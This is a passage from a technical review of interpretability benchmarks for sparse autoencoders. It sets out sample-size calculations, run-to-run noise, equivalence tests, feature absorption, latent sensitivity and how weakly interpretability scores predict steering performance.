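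Van der Ben and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.16 for detection scores, depending on the language model and the texts, so 0.10 is a reasonable round figure for σ. The margin is then 0.028 with 100 latents per dictionary and 0.009 with 1,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many latents.

The margin helps to judge a gap that somebody has already measured. Planning a study takes more latents than the margin suggests, because if the true gap is exactly as large as the margin, half of all studies will miss it. To find a true gap δ 80% of the time, researchers need

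n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

latents from each dictionary. The 0.84 is the number of standard errors that gives the 80% chance. With σ at 0.10, a true gap of 0.03 takes about 175 latents each, a gap of 0.02 about 390, and a gap of 0.01 about 1,570. If σ is 0.16, as the quartiles from the 2024 tests of the pipeline suggested, the last figure rises to about 4,000.

The table applies both formulas to the sample sizes of five studies, assuming σ = 0.10 for all of them. The studies used different tests, so their real margins differ somewhat from those in the table.

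| Study | Latents per dictionary | 95% margin | True gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | 100 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 200 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | about 250 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Paulo and colleagues, on transcoders | 500 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

Simulation scoring needs far larger samples. The intervals that Braun and colleagues published for about 200 latents imply a standard deviation of about 0.28, so detecting a gap of 0.01 between two dictionaries would take more than 12,000 latents from each.

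Comparing many dictionaries at once requires an even larger gap or more latents. Seven architectures make 21 pairs, and if all seven were equal, about one pair would still appear to differ in a 95% test by chance. The usual correction divides the permitted error rate by 21. This widens the margin for 1,000 latents from 0.009 to 0.014, and detecting a gap of 0.01 then takes about 3,000 latents per dictionary.

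SAEBench, however, tests each architecture at three widths and six levels of sparsity, which gives 18 dictionaries and 18,000 scored latents per architecture. If one architecture were better by the same amount at every setting, averaging over all 18 would reveal a gap as small as about 0.003. Scoring too few latents can therefore explain a tie between two particular dictionaries, but it's a weak explanation for a tie between architectures.

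### Five runs on one dictionary

These calculations assume that sampling latents is the main source of noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the total noise directly by running SAEBench's evaluations five times on the same dictionary, with a new random seed each time. The dictionary was a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, fitted to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its interpretability score averaged 0.839, and the standard deviation between runs, or reseed noise, was s = 0.004.

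Chanin then worked out how far apart two dictionaries must be for a single run of each to tell them apart. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of s√2. If s were known exactly, the 95% threshold would be 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s. Chanin therefore replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for this uncertainty:

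smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s ≈ 0.016

This is nearly twice the 0.009 that the sampling formula gives for 1,000 latents. Most of the difference comes from having only five runs. Chanin repeated the measurement on three other dictionaries and found similar noise.

| Dictionary | Mean, new latents each run | Standard deviation | Mean, same latents each run | Standard deviation |
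|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.846 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.829 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 latents | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.858 | 0.003 |

If the true noise is the same for all four, pooling their 20 runs gives a standard deviation of 0.0035 and a threshold of about 0.011. Researchers can also estimate the noise from a single run by dividing the standard deviation of its 1,000 scores by √1,000, which gives the standard error of the mean. A reseed noise of 0.003 to 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.13 between latents, so the assumption of 0.10 was about right.

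Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. For S runs of each dictionary, Chanin gives the formula

threshold = t × s √(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. The paper says that this comes to about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula actually gives 2.27s and 1.46s. With s at 0.004, the thresholds are therefore 0.009 and 0.006. Since each run draws new latents, three runs of 1,000 are much the same as one run of 3,000.

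By this standard, the score does separate the two Gemma dictionaries. The wider one scores 0.019 higher, which exceeds even the single-run threshold, and the averages over five runs leave little doubt about the difference. This agrees with SAEBench's finding that scores rise with width.

### Latent sampling and judge noise

For the right-hand columns of the table, Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run. The variation between these runs therefore comes from the language models that write and apply the descriptions, and perhaps from new test texts. Averaged over the four dictionaries, the variance is about half as large as when each run samples new latents. Sampling latents and scoring them therefore seem to contribute about equally, but this split is imprecise because the standard deviations come from only five runs and are rounded to three decimal places.

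Using the same latents in every run reduces the variation between runs, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. On the two Gemma dictionaries, the fixed set scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher than the average of the random sets. If these differences are due to chance in which latents were chosen, every run with the fixed set repeats the same error, and the small standard deviation doesn't reflect it. The differences are two to three times the reseed noise, which is rather large for chance, so the fixed and random variants may also differ in some other way.

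Using the same latents reduces the real error in a comparison if each latent has a counterpart in the other dictionary. Researchers can then compare scores in pairs, and if the paired scores have correlation r, the variance of the gap is multiplied by 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.5, half as many latents give the same precision. Latents usually have such counterparts across snapshots of one dictionary during training, but mostly not across separately trained dictionaries. Chanin suggests developing reproducible selections of latents that carry over from one training run to another.

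The split also affects whether to test more latents or use more texts per latent. Suppose half the variance comes from differences between latents and half from errors in testing each one. Doubling the number of latents then halves the variance of the mean, while doubling the number of texts per latent reduces it by at most a quarter, because more texts reduce only the testing error.

### The true gaps are small too

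Chanin describes a threshold well below 0.04 as good enough for almost any plausible comparison from single runs. Whether it is depends on how far apart dictionaries score, and another of Chanin's experiments suggests that the usable range is narrow. Chanin compared the 16,000-latent Gemma dictionary with one that had random weights and the same L0 of about 124, scoring 200 latents in each of three runs. The trained dictionary averaged 0.790 and the random one 0.694. This gap is about ten times its standard error, so the score easily identifies a dictionary that has learned nothing. But if a good dictionary scores only 0.096 above a random one, the single-run threshold of 0.016 is a sixth of the usable range.

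To test whether the benchmark can separate dictionaries that people might actually compare, Chanin trained two sets of dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them repeatedly during training. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents.

One set had four deliberately different dictionaries: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with k = 50, and the same pair with k = 100. Each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and Chanin saved 28 snapshots along the way. The signal-to-noise ratio for each measurement is

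SNR = standard deviation between the dictionaries' average scores / standard deviation between snapshots of one dictionary

after removing the smooth trend that comes from training. This is close in spirit to discriminative power. The interpretability score has an SNR of 1.8, while the squared error of the reconstruction has 14.2.

Chanin says that when the ratio is 2 or less, picking a winner from one snapshot is roughly a coin flip. This is too harsh for a ratio of 1.8. If the dictionaries' true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the chance that one snapshot of each puts two dictionaries in the right order is

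chance of the right order = 1/2 + arctan(SNR)/π

which is 84% for an SNR of 1.8. The ranking would be wrong about one time in six. The set can't show how much of this comes from architecture, because the dictionaries also differ in k, and sparsity by itself changes the score.

The SNR also gives a rough idea of how large the gaps were. If the noise between snapshots was about the same as the reseed noise, 0.003 to 0.004, the four dictionaries' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.006. Most pairs would then differ by less than the single-run threshold. An evaluation that repeats to within half a percent is therefore not precise enough to separate these dictionaries, because their scores differ by less than half a percent or only slightly more.

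### Training the same dictionary again

Chanin's other set is closer to the choices researchers make when adjusting a design. All the dictionaries were Matryoshka SAEs with k = 100, but they differed in how many nested sizes, from one to four, training randomly sampled at each step. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds, on 300 million tokens, and used nine snapshots from each of the twelve runs.

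Training dictionaries from several seeds lets researchers measure training-seed noise, the spread in score between dictionaries that differ only in the random seed. Chanin divided the variance in each measurement into differences between variants, between seeds within a variant, and between snapshots within a run. In simulations of pure noise, the share for variants exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials and 0.10 in about 2%. Chanin therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference between variants, and a share between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence.

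Only seven of the 34 measurements passed 0.20, and the interpretability score isn't one of them. Four of the seven are basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire.

| Source of variance in the interpretability score | Share |
|---|---|
| Variant | 0.16 |
| Training seed | 0.11 |
| Snapshot | 0.72 |

"Weak evidence" seems a fair description of 0.16. Chanin's simulation left out training-seed noise, but an ordinary analysis of variance can include it by treating each training run's average as one observation. The ratio to test is

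F = 0.16 / (0.11/3) ≈ 4.4

and chance produces a ratio this large about one time in twenty. The rankings support the same reading. The three seeds ranked the four variants in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but they didn't all pick the same winner. Three unrelated rankings of four items would agree that well about 5% of the time. Among 34 measurements, one or two results of this kind would turn up even if the variants were identical.

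Training seeds don't seem to be the main problem for this score. Averaging nine snapshots doesn't completely remove the random variation between them, and what remains would by itself produce a seed share of 0.72/9, or 0.08. That leaves only about 0.03 for real differences between training runs. Most of the variance is between snapshots of the same run, partly because the score rises during training. With only three seeds per variant, all these shares are imprecise.

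Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different seeds have only about 30% of their latents in common, so the small share for seeds doesn't mean that the runs learned the same latents.

Training-seed noise could matter more for other architectures, and scoring more latents won't reduce it. If it has a standard deviation τ, and researchers train R dictionaries of each architecture and score n latents from each, then

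standard error of the gap = √(2(τ² + σ²/n) / R)

Suppose a dictionary's mean score varies between training seeds with a standard deviation τ of 0.01, and the scores of individual latents vary within a dictionary with a standard deviation σ of 0.10. With one dictionary per architecture and 1,000 latents sampled from each, the gap between two architectures has a standard error of 0.0148. Scoring an unlimited number of latents would lower it only to 0.0141, while training three dictionaries of each architecture would lower it to 0.0086. Variation between training seeds is also large in some of SAEBench's other measurements. In one test of whether latents can remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, training seeds account for 45% of the variance and variants for 9%.

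### Why means are steadier than single latents

A mean score can repeat to within 0.004 even when scores for single latents have the poor intraclass correlations that van der Ben and colleagues found, because independent errors mostly cancel in an average. Chanin's figures suggest that one pipeline can show both.

When the same 1,000 latents are tested again, their mean score changes by about 0.0025. If the errors on different latents are independent, the typical error on one latent is √1,000 times larger, or about 0.08. The lasting differences between latents are about as large, which gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.5, on the border between poor and moderate reliability. This estimate is very rough, and any value from 0 to 0.8 would fit the data.

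Errors that affect many latents in the same direction don't cancel. If the errors on any two latents have a correlation r, the variance of the mean is

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 1,000 latents have a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, the variance of the mean score is eleven times as large as it would be with independent errors. The mean is then only as precise as one from about 91 independent latents.

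Such errors can come from a shared set of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues drew texts five times and computed the average detection score for each draw. On Pythia-160M, these averages had a standard deviation of about 0.007, roughly twice what independent errors would produce. On Apertus-8B, the standard deviation was 0.002, no more than independent errors would produce.

Changes in the judging model or the settings can have the same effect. As a check, Chanin compared the 16,000-latent dictionary's mean score of 0.820 with the 0.828 published in SAEBench, and attributes the difference to reseed noise. The difference is more than twice the standard deviation of 0.003, but with only one published score, it could still be due to chance. The same dictionary's score of 0.790 in the experiment with 200 latents is clearer evidence. Sampling fewer latents makes a mean noisier but shouldn't lower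 it on average, and this drop of 0.03 is about five times its standard error. Chanin attributes the drop to the reduced set-up, but the only change listed for this score is the number of latents. Some other setting has probably changed too, and the effect is twice as large as the smallest difference that Chanin considers reliable.

Reseeding can't reveal errors that come from the corpus or the judging model, because every run uses the same ones. If the scorer is biased by 0.01 towards one dictionary's latents, scoring more latents will make researchers more confident in a gap that is still off by 0.01.

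### "No significant gap" and "equal"

Two methods may differ in ways that matter even when the gap between their scores isn't significant. Van der Ben and colleagues write of their own comparison of architectures that small effects "do not prove that no architectural differences exist".

Showing that two dictionaries are equivalent takes a different test. Researchers must first choose a margin of equivalence, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can call the dictionaries equivalent, with at most a 5% risk of doing so when the true gap is as large as the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the gap is above minus the margin, and the other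 whether it is below plus the margin.

Van der Ben and colleagues' scores for their Pythia dictionaries illustrate three possible results. The intervals assume 250 latents per dictionary, and the equivalence margin is 0.02.

| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Significant at 95%? | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU minus BatchTopK, detection | 0.001 | −0.012 to 0.014 | No | Yes |
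| BatchTopK minus ReLU, fuzzing | 0.009 | −0.004 to 0.022 | No | No |
| Matryoshka minus BatchTopK, detection | 0.021 | 0.005 to 0.037 | Yes, barely | No |

BatchTopK and ReLU tie on detection to within 0.02, but the fuzzing sample is too small to tell whether they tie there too. Reporting only significance would hide this difference between the first two rows. These results apply to single dictionaries, since each architecture was trained only once.

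Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. Suppose that at one layer the trained model's latents score 0.01 higher on average than the random model's. If σ is 0.10, the standard error of that gap is 0.014 and its 90% interval runs from −0.013 to 0.033. The gap isn't significant, but the result doesn't show that the two models are equivalent within 0.02 either. A sample of 100 is too small to show that even when the measured gap is zero, because the interval extends 0.023 either side of the estimate. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about 430 latents per dictionary for a margin of 0.02 and about 1,700 for a margin of 0.01.

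Averaging the gap across layers narrows its confidence interval. In Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues scored 800 latents across eight layers for each version of the model. With that many latents, the 90% interval for the average gap would extend 0.008 either side, so versions with a measured gap below 0.012 would count as equivalent to within 0.02.

The 100-latent comparison would pass with a margin of 0.05. Whether 0.05 is reasonable depends on the scale. In the AUROC scores listed for Pythia-6.9B, the trained model averaged 0.92 and the control 0.51, so 0.05 is about an eighth of that gap. On SAEBench's accuracy scale, a trained dictionary beat a random one by only 0.096, so two dictionaries could differ by half that much and still count as equal.

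## Which measurements separate dictionaries that this score does not?

If two dictionaries tie on the interpretability score, they may be alike, or the score may miss a difference between them. Other measurements can help tell which is true. A clear gap on one of these measurements shows that the dictionaries differ, though possibly in a way that we wouldn't expect an interpretability score to reflect.

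### SAEBench's other measurements

Karvonen and colleagues made eight measurements of each dictionary. The table gives the leading architecture on each measurement for Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 65,000 latents and an L0 in the usual range of about 40 to 200.

| Measurement | What it tests | Leading architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts well when the SAE's copy replaces its activations | BatchTopK (L0 below 100) |
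| Interpretability score | Whether descriptions predict which texts activate the latents | None named |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but no other knowledge | None named |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent identifies a given concept | Matryoshka, or close to it |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent still fires when a more specific one applies | Matryoshka |
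| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact without changing related ones | Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue | Matryoshka |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact | Matryoshka |

For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then remove the 20 latents most related to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set. If those latents capture gender and little else, the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Matryoshka's leads of 30 to 40% are mainly on this test and the absorption test.

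Matryoshka does best on most of the other tests but slightly worse than most other architectures on reconstruction, so a researcher who compared them on reconstruction alone would have rejected it. At an L0 below 100, it recovers less of the model's performance than BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, but more than P-annealing and ReLU.

Matryoshka's advantage often disappears above an L0 of 200, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that its gains may shrink or disappear in narrower dictionaries. Its lead on spurious correlation removal doesn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model only weakly represents concepts such as professions. Scores on that test also varied a lot between training seeds in Chanin's experiment.

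ReLU dictionaries recover the least of the model's performance, and all six other architectures beat them on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. But at an L0 above 200, wide ReLU dictionaries do best on sparse probing. Matryoshka and ReLU both differ from the rest in ways that the interpretability score hardly reflects.

Karvonen and colleagues also used these measurements to compare SAEs fitted to the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs fitted to a randomly initialised version. The SAEs fitted to the trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on targeted probe perturbation. They advise caution in interpreting this gap, because most of the tests are meant to compare dictionaries fitted to the same model. A random model contains little information about professions or sentiment for even a good dictionary to find, so part of the gap reflects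 the model and not the dictionary.

### Feature absorption

Because of absorption, a latent can have a good description and still miss cases. Absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "this word is 'short'" implies "this word starts with S".

Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for whatever is specific to "short". Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both to be active, each with a strength of 1, so a ReLU dictionary pays a sparsity penalty of 2λ. Training can lower this by turning the "short" latent's direction to

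(s + w)/√2

With a strength of √2, this latent alone reconstructs the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include s twice. In a TopK dictionary, the same change frees one of the k places for another latent.

The "starts with S" latent might still fire on 95% of the words it should, such as "sun" and "seven", and miss an arbitrary 5%. The explainer sees only words that activate this latent, so it describes the latent as "words starting with S". It describes the other latent as "the word 'short'". Both descriptions fit the texts that activate their latents, so both can score high.

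Matryoshka training discourages absorption because each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own. If the smallest dictionary has a "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature, its reconstruction gets worse when "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short".

To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect a token's first letter from the model's activations. The classifier's direction stands in for the true feature. They identify the main latents for that letter and calculate how much of the SAE's representation along this direction comes from other latents:

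absorption = A / (A + M)

M is the contribution of the main latents, and A is the contribution of the absorbing ones. If the "short" latent has absorbed the feature completely, M is 0 and absorption on that token is 1. The dictionary's result is the average absorption over all test tokens that the classifier gets right. The measurement covers only spelling, so it involves a tiny share of the latents. A dictionary might behave differently on other hierarchies, such as pigs and mammals.

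Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and it also tends to be worse at a low L0. Wider and sparser dictionaries usually get higher interpretability scores, so choosing a dictionary's size and sparsity by that score would tend to increase absorption.

### Does a latent fire whenever it should?

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, where a latent fails to fire on texts that fit its pattern. Two different probabilities are involved:

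match = P(text fits the description, given that the latent fires)

sensitivity = P(latent fires, given that the text fits the pattern)

The usual test checks how often the concept is present when a latent fires, but almost never how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Suppose a latent appears to respond to harmful requests, which occur in one window of text in 1,000, but it fires on only half of them. SAEBench takes its four active windows from the half it fires on. A request that the latent misses can enter the test only as one of the ten random windows, which happens in about one test in 200, so the latent can get a perfect score in the other 199.

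If the latent fires on all harmful requests, understanding its role may reveal how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on half, the findings apply only to that half.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the second probability without descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. EleutherAI's test used texts written from descriptions, so a failure could come from either the description or the latent. When Tian and colleagues added descriptions to the prompt, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

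To check whether the generated texts fit, people compared texts with a latent's known examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. Most of the failures therefore came from the latents rather than from badly written texts.

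In the main test, on a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24. Among the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. So a high score usually goes with adequate sensitivity, but about 6% of these high-scoring latents miss at least half the cases they seem to cover.

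Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity was also somewhat higher when more latents were active per token. Both trends remained after Tian and colleagues allowed for how often latents fire.

The figures leave out many latents, however. To be included, a latent needed at least fifteen examples in 2 million tokens and had to keep firing on at least 90% of them after the researchers cut them to snippets. These requirements excluded 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The remaining latents are probably simpler and more common than average, so sensitivity across the whole dictionary could be lower.

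Sensitivity is much less useful for separating architectures. Tian and colleagues tested SAEBench's seven architectures and found that ReLU was consistently low, last on Gemma-2-2B and near the bottom on Pythia-160M. The results were too noisy for strong claims about the others. A typical dictionary had about 650 latents left after exclusions, so if sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.2 between latents, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.02 between two dictionaries. Matryoshka's sensitivity also fell as its dictionaries got wider, although its design reduces absorption, so the absorption that SAEBench measures is evidently not the only reason that latents miss cases.

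### A benchmark without a judging model

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tried to measure interpretability without a language model as judge. They chose 1,000 familiar subjects and had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of stories about each. The two stories in a pair describe opposites. For "computer", one is about an immensely powerful machine and the other about a device that can't add two numbers.

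For each pair, they average every latent's activation over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, V₁ and V₂. The contrastive score depends on the latent that differs most between the stories:

contrastive score = max |V₁ − V₂|

The independence score depends on the latent whose activity on this subject is furthest from its average over all the subjects:

independence score = max |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂)|

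Both scores also involve a rescaling step. The final score is

contrastive score + independence score − 0.25 × sparsity

The sparsity term appears to grow with the number of active latents, so the penalty favours dictionaries with a low L0.

Because this benchmark takes the maximum, one highly responsive latent per subject is enough for a good result, even if the other 65,000 are muddled. This makes it very different from an average over 1,000 latents. When Gulko and colleagues averaged over all latents instead of taking the maximum, the benchmark agreed less well with SAEBench.

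Gulko and colleagues judged their benchmark by how well it agreed with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which they treated as the ground truth for 48 dictionaries. Adding the penalty raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.71. With the penalty, the benchmarks put 77% of pairs of dictionaries in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the value 0.25 because it gave the best agreement among those they tried, apparently on the same 48 dictionaries, so the agreement may be weaker on new ones.

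This validation can't show that CE-Bench corrects SAEBench's scores. If SAEBench puts two dictionaries in the wrong order, CE-Bench agrees with it more closely by repeating the mistake than by avoiding it. Some of the agreement must also come from L0, which affects SAEBench's score and enters CE-Bench's formula directly. That agreement could exist even if neither benchmark could distinguish two architectures at the same L0.

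CE-Bench ranks TopK and P-annealing highest among six architectures. It hasn't been tried on Matryoshka, where SAEBench's other measurements found the largest differences and for which Gulko and colleagues had no SAEBench score to compare with. Its practical advantage is that it is inexpensive to run and always gives the same dictionary the same score. Gulko and colleagues recommend it as a quick filter during development, alongside other measurements.

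### Does a higher score predict better steering?

Small gaps in interpretability would still matter if they predicted how useful a dictionary is. Wang and colleagues tested this for steering in October 2025, using 90 SAEs that cover three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity.

To push the model's output towards a latent's concept, they change the activation vector x to

x + α m v

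where v is the latent's decoder direction, m is a typical scale such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. A language model rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. For each SAE, they tested 100 latents, choosing α on five instructions and measuring the result on five others.

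Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The SAE with the higher interpretability score therefore also steered better in about 65% of pairs, which is better than guessing but unreliable for choosing between two SAEs.

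The correlation was stronger in sparser dictionaries. Among dictionaries with matched L0, it was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.35 at about 80, 0.18 at 160 and 320, and negative at 520 and 820. The score may therefore be more informative at the L0 values most researchers use.

Even these figures don't isolate the effect of architecture. Each sparsity group contains 15 SAEs, one for each combination of five architectures and three language models. If one model's SAEs do better on both scores, the correlation will be positive even if architecture makes no difference. Comparing architectures on one model at one L0 would leave only ten pairs of SAEs.

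Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

change in confidence = −log p(after) + log p(before)

where p is the probability of the most likely token. They formed groups of latents with large changes in either direction and kept the group that steered best for each SAE. The table gives the average steering scores before and after this selection.

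| Architecture | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.133 → 0.516 | 0.194 → 0.464 | 0.161 → 0.353 |
| Gated | 0.117 → 0.303 | 0.132 → 0.395 | 0.122 → 0.143 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 → 0.238 | 0.155 → 0.448 | 0.113 → 0.258 |
| ReLU | 0.142 → 0.280 | 0.183 → 0.364 | 0.140 → 0.393 |
| TopK | 0.142 → 0.301 | 0.192 → 0.325 | 0.174 → 0.300 |

The architectures steer about equally badly before selection but differ a good deal after it. BatchTopK then ranks first or second on every model. The other four rank differently from model to model, so most of these gaps aren't evidence of general differences between architectures. Keeping the best group for each SAE also favors results that were good by chance.

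After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study's first version instead compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection and found a correlation of −0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability scores poorly predict which SAEs will steer well.

The result is weaker evidence about individual latents. The interpretability score is still an average over 1,000 latents from the whole dictionary, while the steering score now comes from a small, unusual group. That mismatch alone could make the correlation disappear. Researchers would have to compare the two scores latent by latent to find out whether clearly described latents steer better.

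### Should the score rank architectures at all?

A defender of the score can reply that it was not meant to do any of this. OpenAI's original pipeline tested descriptions of single neurons and had no competing architectures to rank. Descriptions remain useful even if their average score predicts nothing about steering. Wang and colleagues make this point themselves, and expect descriptions to help with filtering data and choosing concepts to steer towards.

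On this view, the scores may well tie because the dictionaries' latents are about equally easy to describe. Sensitivity doesn't clearly separate the five architectures that also tend to tie on SAEBench's other tests. Matryoshka stands out on those tests, but none of them shows that a typical Matryoshka latent is easier to describe than a typical TopK latent, so the two could be equal in that respect.

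This is a fair defence of the ties on SAEBench, and it explains why a large gap in absorption needn't produce a gap in interpretability. This defence is weaker for sensitivity. Someone who reads that a latent responds to harmful requests will expect it to fire on them, and may rely on it to detect them. If the latent misses half of them, its description is misleading, and a test of descriptions should find that fault.
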